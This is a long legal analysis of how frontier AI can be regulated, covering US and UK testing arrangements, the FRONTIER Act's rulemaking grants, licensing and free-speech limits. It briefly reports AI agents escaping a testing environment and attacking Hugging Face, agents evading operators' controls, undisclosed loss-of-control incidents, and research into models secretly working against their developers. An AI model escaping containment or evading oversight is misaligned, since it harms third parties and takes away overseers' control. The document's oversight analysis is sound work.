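The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department and has never been a regulator. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and it releases its testing software, Inspect, for free. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers could get past the model's safeguards in most cases, but neither institute had the power to make Anthropic fix them.

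Leading developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it early access to new models later that year.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, whose text is in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities:

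1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities.
2. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

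The 30 days therefore come before a model's release to partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public usually gets a model later than partners do, so the total delay can be longer. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

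Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause has a limited effect because, after *Youngstown*, a president probably could not have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. It stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for one, but section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models. A later president could also repeal section 3(c) with a new order, as Linklaters warns developers.

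*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by early August. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Because the framework is unpublished and the benchmarks are classified, outsiders have little way of telling which models the government thinks it should see, or whether a developer has refused to show it one.

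### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
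- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them independently;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It is not legally binding, though its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

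The accord has already had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators and linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One evaluator, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

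### If a company declines

A developer can refuse early access under the order, or never sign the accord, without breaking any law. The government can still test the model once it is on sale, but by then customers can use any dangerous capability it has. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if the government defines covered models too narrowly or has too little time to find the risks.

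The government can still pressure a developer that refuses early access. It is a major customer for many of these companies, and the June letter showed that it can disrupt a single company's business overnight. If officials threatened an export restriction after every refusal, the review would be voluntary only in name. Developers would also find it hard to challenge such a restriction in court.

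The British institute has less to bargain with. If a developer refuses to cooperate, ministers can do little more than complain publicly or ask Parliament to pass a new law. By contrast, a developer that rejects the EU's voluntary code of practice is still bound by the AI Act.

### How advice becomes binding

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) evade their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as notifying the government and confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work. The practices are voluntary, but such government advice can gain legal force in several ways.

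A government can make voluntary guidance binding on its contractors by writing it into their contracts. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, is only advice to most companies, but the Defense Department made it a condition of many defence contracts. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations of this sort. The Pentagon could also make a cyber test designed by the Center a contract condition.

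Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute. Texas's 2025 AI act gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI risk framework or a similar one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Both laws give developers a reason to read NIST's advice without compelling them to adopt it. When a US federal agency makes a standard compulsory by referring to it in a rule, the rule covers only the edition it names, so a standards body cannot change the law by publishing a new edition.

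Courts can use standards to decide whether a company was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could argue that the developer should have run a well-known government test, even if its competitors had not. That would help the hospital recover its losses, but only after the attack.

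### Promises as consumer protection

When a company breaks a promise to the public, a regulator may be able to treat the promise as deceptive. The FTC did not need a general privacy rule to act against Facebook. It accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order requiring it to keep them. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

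California is now trying something similar with AI safety. On 16 November 2026, its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which about 700 of its AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

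California is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants give up the profits from them, and make each defendant pay $2,500 for every violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

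Consumer protection law works best against specific promises. If a developer announces that it runs a named cyber test on every model and then skips it, the case is fairly simple. A general statement such as "We take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove. A company that fears such lawsuits may also make fewer promises, leaving less to sue over. Bonta's second claim, public nuisance, avoids this problem because it concerns the danger to the public, regardless of what OpenAI said.

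### Making policy one order at a time

A body with power to issue orders can develop a policy without writing a rule. The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), often called *Chenery II*. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was deciding whether to approve a utility holding company's reorganization plan, the company's managers bought preferred shares. No rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other investors. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 1943 because it rested on a misreading of earlier court cases. The SEC then reached the same result based on its own experience and its statute, and the Court upheld it.

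The majority reasoned that an agency cannot foresee every problem and may need to deal with a new one before it knows enough to write a rule. The choice between rules and individual orders therefore "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". That argument applies well to frontier AI. But the dissenters reasonably objected that the managers had broken no law in force when they bought their shares.

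*Chenery II* does not help a body that has no power to issue orders. Congress had told the SEC to approve only fair plans, but the Center has no mandate to approve anything. The FTC could use the approach against careless AI developers, but its orders have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because the order did not make clear what the company had to do. An order to test models "adequately" might fail for the same reason.

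### When guidance is really a rule

Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), an agency cannot avoid these limits by publishing guidance and treating everyone who ignores it as a lawbreaker. A 1992 EPA rule required some polluters' operating permits to include regular monitoring of their emissions. In 1998 the EPA issued guidance telling state officials to check whether the monitoring in each permit was good enough and to demand more where it was not. Power companies and industry associations sued.

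The EPA pointed to a closing paragraph that described the document as guidance only, but the court gave this disclaimer little weight. The court held that guidance is binding "for all practical purposes" if an agency treats it like a rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads people to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply. It set the whole document aside because the EPA had in effect changed its 1992 rule without notice and comment.

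The EPA could have fixed that mistake by proposing the same policy as a rule, but a body without rulemaking power doesn't have that option. The FTC, for example, might declare that any developer departing from NIST's ten practices was acting unfairly, and bring cases without proving that the departure was likely to harm anyone. A court would probably not let it use the practices that way.

Agencies without rulemaking power can still publish strong advice. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA guidance on permits for coal mines because state officials and mining companies were legally free to ignore it. The court accepted that companies might feel pressure to comply, but this pressure did not make the guidance a rule. The Center's practices look safe under this test as long as nobody enforces them. India's 2024 advisory caused so much confusion partly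 because platforms could not tell whether they were free to ignore it.

### Do companies keep their promises?

Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that they are faster and better informed than rules. They are certainly fast. The US administration finished its testing framework about two months after the order, and OpenAI found its four evaluators within two months of signing the accord. The European Commission, by comparison, needed at least eight months for a mostly procedural act.

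Developers can also voluntarily give evaluators extensive access. ITPro reports that OpenAI's evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers who made them. But the European Commission can demand weights and source code by law, without developers' consent. Consent matters more for the conversations, since researchers who are worried about a fine have good reason to say as little as possible.

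AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. The scores count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have protected their weights well without disclosing it, but outsiders can't check.

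Companies can also keep a promise late, or dispute what it meant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but Google denied it. If California's figures are right, OpenAI was much more open with investigators who could issue subpoenas than with the public.

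The accord's outside evaluations may improve on this record, but each company chooses its own evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests companies run themselves or buy from assessors they pick. An evaluator that wants more work has some reason to be lenient. Publishing the results would help, and OpenAI says reports will follow.

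Voluntary arrangements therefore seem to work reasonably well for learning about models when developers want to cooperate. They are much less dependable when a finding would cost the developer money. The accord's signatories promise to fix the problems their evaluators find, but none of its four commitments requires a company to hold back a profitable model until it has fixed them.

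## What does an enabling statute for a frontier-AI regulator have to say?

To turn voluntary promises into legal duties, Congress has to give someone the power to make rules, and the wording of that grant will largely decide which rules survive a lawsuit. The most detailed wording so far is in section 3 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It makes five grants of authority to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

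| Clause | What the rules cover | Must the Under Secretary act? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | Minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks | Yes | Within 180 days of enactment, with a review every year |
| 3(c) | Licensing and oversight of independent verification organizations | Yes | Within 180 days |
| 3(d) | Which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties | Yes | Within 180 days |
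| 3(e) | Formats and procedures for reports, redactions and sharing reports with state attorneys general | No | No deadline |
| 3(f) | Higher thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending | No | A review at least every two years |

The framework duty applies to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that over the previous three years have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire a licensed verifier.

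### Notice and comment in 180 days

Section 3(a) requires notice and comment for every regulation under the act, following the steps in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act:

1. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register and cites its legal authority.
2. Anyone may send written comments. Section 553 sets no minimum period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.
3. The agency considers the comments. Courts expect it to answer the significant ones and may set the rule aside if it doesn't.
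4. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

The White House also reviews significant rules before the agency proposes them and again before it issues the final text, and each review can take up to 90 days. Two full reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or read the comments. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules while setting up a new office. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, and that the quickest had taken about a year.

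The Under Secretary would still have the power to make the rules after missing the deadline. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003), the Supreme Court held that officials can usually still act after a statutory deadline if Congress has not provided otherwise. The harm from a delay depends on whether developers' duties have to wait for the rules. Large developers must publish a framework within a year of enactment even if no rules exist by then. But very large developers have up to a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licenses the first available one, so late licensing rules would delay outside assessment.

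Congress could shorten the wait by allowing interim rules, which take effect before the agency considers public comments. In October 2006 it gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue "interim final regulations" on security at chemical plants, and the department published them in April 2007. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause. The Under Secretary could still claim "good cause" under section 553 to skip the comment period, but courts read that exception narrowly and seldom accept a tight deadline as sufficient.

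The yearly review of the framework rules has a similar problem. A revision could easily take more than a year, so officials might have to start the next review before they had finished acting on the last one. A list of cyber tests needs to be updated much faster than that. US drug law has a faster procedure, which lets the Attorney General temporarily add a new drug to the list of controlled substances, on 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power against a nondelegation challenge. An AI statute could similarly let the regulator require a new test for a year or two while it completes the full procedure.

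### What the agency should aim for

A grant also needs an intelligible principle. The FRONTIER Act's best candidate is its definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions are acceptable if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or evading its developer's control.

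This is more guidance than the Supreme Court has required in the past. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court unanimously upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", without requiring Congress to specify how much pollution was too much.

The definition is easier to defend as law than as safety policy. Suppose a model would probably bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple calculation its benefits would outweigh its risk. Many people would still refuse to run that risk, and those who would gain may not be those who would lose. US nuclear law uses a stricter standard. A reactor must provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and in 1987 a federal appeals court held that regulators may not consider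 cost in deciding what is adequate. Either standard would probably satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, so Congress can choose between them on policy grounds.

The bill applies its benefit-and-risk definition to verifiers' assessments and licences but not to the framework rules, and section 3(b) sets no separate goal for those rules. A court could probably find enough guidance in the definitions of a framework and of catastrophic risk, and in section 4(a)'s list of what a framework must cover. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that the minimum requirements must be designed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

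Section 3(f) gives clearer directions for changing the thresholds. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The factors to consider include better algorithms and hardware, the changing cost of training, and inflation.

### Four rules tested against the text

Suppose the Under Secretary issued a rule requiring each large developer's framework to include a particular cyber test and explain how the result affects the decision to release a model. Section 3(b) supports this rule well because it names a framework's minimum contents as a subject for rules. It also lets the rules go beyond the list in section 4(a), which they must address "at a minimum". A rule that also set the test's pass mark would be less secure, since section 4(a) refers to risk thresholds "utilized by such developer",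 which suggests that developers choose their own.

Punishing a developer that ignored the cyber-test rule could be harder. The power to make framework rules is in section 3, but the fine of up to $1 million a day is for violating section 4. Section 4(a) requires developers to publish and follow a framework that meets the requirements listed there, and obeying the Under Secretary's rules is not one of them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", so the sponsors evidently meant the rules to bind. A court might well infer the same, because minimum requirements that nobody has to meet would be pointless. But a developer facing a large fine could argue that it had complied with the text of section 4. Adding compliance with the rules to the list in section 4(a) would remove that defense.

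The bill sets up two outside checks on developers, and it lets the Under Secretary write conflict-of-interest rules for one but probably not the other. Licensed verifiers judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough, and section 3(c) expressly allows conflict-of-interest rules for them. The Under Secretary could therefore stop a verifier from selling consulting services to a company it assesses. Every large developer must also hire a compliance auditor to check whether it has followed its own framework. The bill itself bars each side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result, but no clause lets the Under Secretary add to those limits or define "financial interest". A consulting ban for compliance auditors would probably exceed the Under Secretary's powers, even though the conflict is the same.

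A rule lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations would fail more clearly. Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary "increase" the threshold and does not mention lowering it. The instruction to cover every model that presents catastrophic risk is weak support for a power to go lower, because the same clause tells the Under Secretary to review only "whether an increase is warranted". After raising the threshold to 10^27, the Under Secretary could probably return it to 10^26 by repealing the rule that raised it, since federal law treats repeal as a form of rulemaking. A developer that had relied on the higher number might sue.

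Allowing only increases in the threshold has a reasonable purpose, to stop the agency from extending its own reach to smaller developers. But the threshold may need to fall as algorithms improve. If a model trained on 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law. A safer compromise would let the agency lower the threshold as far as a minimum fixed in the statute, perhaps only for models as capable as those already covered.

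A rule requiring approval before release would almost certainly fail, because under section 4(a) the developer reviews its test results and decides whether to deploy the model. Large developers need a current disclosure statement on file before they develop or deploy a frontier model, but it mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contact details. The bill does not let the Under Secretary refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

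The Under Secretary might try to get around this by requiring every framework to include a promise not to release a model without official consent. Although that would formally be a minimum requirement for frameworks, it would give the government a decision that the bill leaves to developers. A court would be unlikely to find such a large power in a clause about a document's contents, especially because the bill has a separate procedure for emergency orders.

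### No catch-all for the rest of the act

The catch-all for the verifier scheme is the only one in the bill. A few clauses let the Under Secretary add details, for example to the information in an incident report. The bill contains no general grant of rulemaking authority, although Trahan's office says the Under Secretary has rulemaking authority "to carry out the Act", which sounds like one.

The bill leaves some important terms undefined. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and the definition includes "loss of control" of a model. It is unclear whether that covers an agent that leaves its test environment for ten minutes and does no harm. The Under Secretary could publish guidance but could not issue a binding definition, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what the phrase means. Section 3(d) expressly lets the Under Secretary work out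 the meaning of two other terms, "substantial modification" and "material modification", which makes it harder to argue that the Under Secretary has an implied power to define the rest.

A wider catch-all could let the Under Secretary define terms in sections 4 and 5 and issue other rules needed to carry out the duties there. Under Hickman and Wildermuth's approach, a general grant supports only rules that spell out duties already in the statute, but the phrase "loss of control" needs that kind of rule. The objection is that a wider clause would add little power and make the bill harder to pass, since developers would worry that a future official might read it more boldly. The clause could therefore expressly exclude any requirement for approval before release. This would take no real power from the agency, which would lose a lawsuit over such a requirement anyway.

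### Letters in place of numbers

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold "specified in subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has no subsection (l). Its definitions are in paragraphs numbered 1 to 22, though an earlier draft may have used letters. L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, and paragraph 12 contains the 10^26 threshold. Section 3's other lettered references to definitions match in the same way, so a court could easily see what Congress meant.

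A literal reading would also make no sense, because nobody would qualify as a frontier developer. That definition depends on the same missing subsection. American judges usually correct such obvious mistakes, but not always. In 2005 Congress let parties appeal certain class-action orders "not less than 7 days" after the order, when it meant not more than seven. Several appeals courts corrected the phrase, but one applied it literally, and Congress amended it in 2009.

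A less obvious error in section 5 could do more harm. Section 5(p) lists the subsections whose violation can lead to a fine. It includes (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on developers, but omits (l), which requires developers to keep unredacted assessment reports for at least five years. The drafters probably meant (l), but a court would hesitate to add an offence to the list, so a developer that destroyed its reports might escape a fine. Section 3(f) also directs the Under Secretary to consider how a new threshold would affect companies "subject to sections 5 and 6", but section 6 only makes the duties cumulative, and the transparency duties are in section 4. A careful lawyer could check these references in an afternoon, and correcting them would remove some easy arguments for developers.

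### The rival proposals

Seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It used the same computing threshold but defined catastrophic risk more narrowly. The definition covered unsupervised cyberattacks by a model and helping a person build a biological or nuclear weapon, but not helping a person build a cyber weapon. The July bill added cyber weapons, which gives a rule on testing whether models help human hackers a much firmer basis. The June draft also had licensed verifiers check both a developer's compliance and the quality of its precautions. The July bill separated those two jobs, and its power to make conflict-of-interest rules does not cover compliance auditors. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)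 reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

An older U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have given the regulator far more power. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on 19 December 2024. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

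| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Rules on what a developer's framework must contain | Compulsory red-teaming standards and an evaluation designed by the regulator |
| Release of a model | The developer decides, except in an emergency | The regulator may prohibit release after a review |
| General rulemaking clause | For verifier licensing only | For the whole section on oversight of models, chips and cloud computing |
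| Computing threshold | The regulator may raise it | Only Congress may change it, after advice from Commerce at least every two years |
| Fine for breaking a rule | Unclear for the framework rules | Up to $1 million a day |
| Deadline for the main rules | 180 days | One year |

S. 5616 handles sanctions better, because its fine expressly covers anyone who breaks the act "or a regulation promulgated under this Act". But it does not expressly make a developer wait for the regulator's review before releasing a new model. The developer must evaluate the model and notify the regulator, which then has 90 days to finish any review. The bill forbids release only if the regulator has already prohibited the model, so a company might release its model the same day it gives notice. The Commerce Secretary could probably close this gap with a rule, since the bill allows regulations on "timelines" for these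 duties. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act has no published text yet, but Broadband Breakfast reports that it would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. According to Politico, as relayed by Lau and colleagues, it would also introduce disclosure duties and audits covering recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. Section 3(b) of the July text would support framework rules on recursive self-improvement only as far as it bears on catastrophic risk. Trahan wanted to add a new subject after four months, which is a good argument for letting the regulator add some subjects itself.

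On 19 November, the day Trahan outlined her revision, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a limited emergency power. Jacobs calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes", which would require either a sound rulemaking clause or a Congress that keeps amending the law. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the legislative text.

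CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has its own draft. The draft would require developers to test their models and submit to independent evaluation, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also mentions a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, but doesn't describe that draft's rulemaking powers.

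The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these proposals it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

### The drafting choices, and how they travel

A European legislature would face most of the same choices but could not copy the American answers. The table assumes a statute that is meant to support compulsory cyber tests and that leaves the details to a regulator.

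| Choice | A version that should work in the United States | What changes under EU law | What changes under German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named subjects | List the subjects of the rules, including tests and auditors' independence | Give the power to the Commission, and specify delegated or implementing acts for each subject | Give the power to the government or a minister, who may pass it to an agency only if the act allows |
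| Criteria | Define the harms to prevent and the factors to weigh | Settle every essential element in the act, however good the criteria | Make the content, purpose and extent of the rules foreseeable from the act |
| Sanctions | Punish breaches of the act and of the rules made under it | Little change | Describe in the act which breaches of the rules lead to a fine |
| Deadlines | Set dates for the first rules and for each review | Also state how long a power to adopt delegated acts lasts | Little change |
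| Residual clause | Allow other rules needed to carry out duties already in the act | Unavailable for delegated acts; an implementing power can cover only uniform conditions | Risky unless the rest of the act limits it closely |
| Interim rules | Allow temporary rules without prior comment, and make them expire | Provide expressly for urgent acts | No section 553 procedure to skip, but temporary rules still need a valid grant |

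The residual clause would change most in an EU statute, because Article 290 TFEU requires delegated powers to be explicitly defined and a clause for "other necessary rules" leaves them open. To let the Commission define "loss of control", an EU drafter would have to name that term. For urgent cases, an EU statute can authorise implementing acts that apply immediately, before the committee of national officials has voted, and normally last no more than six months.

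If a statute has to limit how long the regulator's power lasts, the power can lapse because legislators fail to renew it. The US Congress gave its chemical-security programme an expiry date and renewed it several times, but let it lapse in July 2023. Officials could then no longer enforce rules that had been in place for sixteen years. Automatic renewal, as in the EU AI Act, reduces that risk.

Under German law, the grant to an Under Secretary would be invalid whatever the rules were about, because Article 80 does not allow a statute to give the power directly to an official below a minister. The fine in S. 5616 would also be a problem, because one sentence covers every breach of every regulation. Germany's constitution requires the law to define punishable conduct in advance, and the Constitutional Court enforced that requirement in the beef-labelling case. A German act would itself have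 to identify the kinds of breach, such as releasing a model without the prescribed test.

Raising a computing threshold would need care in Europe too, even though it reduces the burden on companies. A clause that expressly allows increases, as section 3(f) does, answers much of the General Court's objection in the diesel case. But the Commission still could not raise the threshold so far that the strictest duties applied to no one, because that would undo the legislature's decision to regulate frontier models at all.

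## How does the source of power affect licensing, auditing and emergency orders?

A power to make rules does not automatically allow a regulator to decide which models reach the market, send outside experts into a developer's offices to audit it, or order one company to stop immediately. The statute needs separate wording for each of these powers.

### What a licensing scheme needs

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The statute therefore has to contain the ban, because a developer that is free to release its model can ignore a refusal. The statute also needs criteria for deciding applications, a power to attach conditions, a penalty for acting without a licence, and a hearing and appeal for companies that lose.

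American drug law contains most of these parts. Since 1962 a company has needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug. The statute lists the grounds for refusal, which include failure to show that the drug is safe and lack of "substantial evidence" that it works. The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, and a company that loses can go to a federal appeals court.

Merrill believes that the FDA's general grant gave it no power to make binding rules. Even if he is right, the FDA could have kept a dangerous drug off the market, because the statute itself banned unapproved new drugs and set the grounds for refusing approval. Rules mainly saved the FDA time. In 1970 it defined an adequate clinical trial by rule, and in 1973 the Supreme Court let it deny hearings to companies whose evidence plainly fell short of that definition.

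A frontier-AI statute could start the same way. Congress could forbid the release of a frontier model without a licence and tell the regulator to refuse any model that would give a novice substantial help with a cyberattack. The regulator could then judge each application on the developer's test results while writing hardly any rules. The first applicants would have to guess which tests would satisfy the regulator, and it might treat similar companies differently until its decisions formed a pattern.

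A court is very unlikely to read a licensing scheme into vaguer statutory language. Section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act limits agencies' orders and sanctions, as well as their rules, to the power Congress has delegated. An agency that inferred a licensing power from a duty to promote safety would have to invent the ban on unlicensed activity, the licensing criteria and the penalty. It would probably also face a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

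Even an express ban on operating without a filing does not create a licensing scheme unless the regulator has grounds to refuse the filing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that operated without the required disclosure statement would owe $10,000 a day, but the Under Secretary could not refuse a statement because of a model's dangers, so the Act would create only a register of developers.

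The ban also has to cover the right activity. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider requiring a licence before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights, and before it sells access over the internet. A statute that covered only release would not apply to a model that a company trained and used internally.

### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licence to release it is a prior restraint, meaning government control of speech before publication. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could survive that objection if it included four safeguards:

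- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

They think a law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

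The First Amendment may apply to some parts of a model and not to others. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, because people write and discuss them. Like LawAI, they expect less protection for weights, which only instruct a machine. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician objected to needing a licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals court protected his source code, which people can read, but expressly left open whether object code, the version that a machine runs, was protected. Mark and Scher overstate the decision by reading it as denying that protection. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a new ruling.

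Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat the text a model produces as the speech of the person using the model. A regulator that refuses a licence because a model explains how to make a pathogen is objecting to the content of that text. Courts usually strike down content-based restrictions on speech unless the government has a compelling interest and has tailored the restriction narrowly to it.

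Mark and Scher believe that a well-drafted safety test could meet this standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without proof that the groups involved planned an imminent attack on the United States. The case helps the government answer the objection that a harm is speculative, but it is less help in showing that a rule is properly tailored. The terrorism law covered help to named organizations, whereas refusing a licence for a model also affects every lawful user. A test of whether a model can break into a computer would be easier to defend than a test of what it will discuss. Courts have often upheld controls on what software does, including a requirement that a seller of automatic trading software register with the commodity futures regulator.

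The four safeguards are easy to write into a statute and mostly good practice anyway, so it makes sense to include them whether or not model weights count as speech. But the need for clear standards limits how far a regulator can rely on case-by-case decisions. A statute that let officials refuse any model they considered "unsafe" would give them the open-ended discretion that courts distrust most when speech is involved.

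### Is procedure the bigger obstacle?

Mark and Scher regard agency procedure as the largest obstacle to licensing. Besides public comment and White House review, they cite the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before it puts identical questions to ten or more people. They say approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days when the Office's own 60-day review is included. A regulator that changed its safety questions might need approval again. Even if there were fewer than ten frontier developers, the regulator would probably still need approval, because the Office's regulations treat questions in a general rule as reaching at least ten people.

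They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from all three procedures. Their timetable is a good reason to worry about rules, but much less of a reason to worry about licensing decisions. Approving or refusing one model is an order, which requires neither public comment nor White House regulatory review. If the statute contained usable criteria, the regulator could judge its first model before finishing any rule. A complete exemption from public comment would also remove an early chance for outsiders to point out that a test measures the wrong thing.

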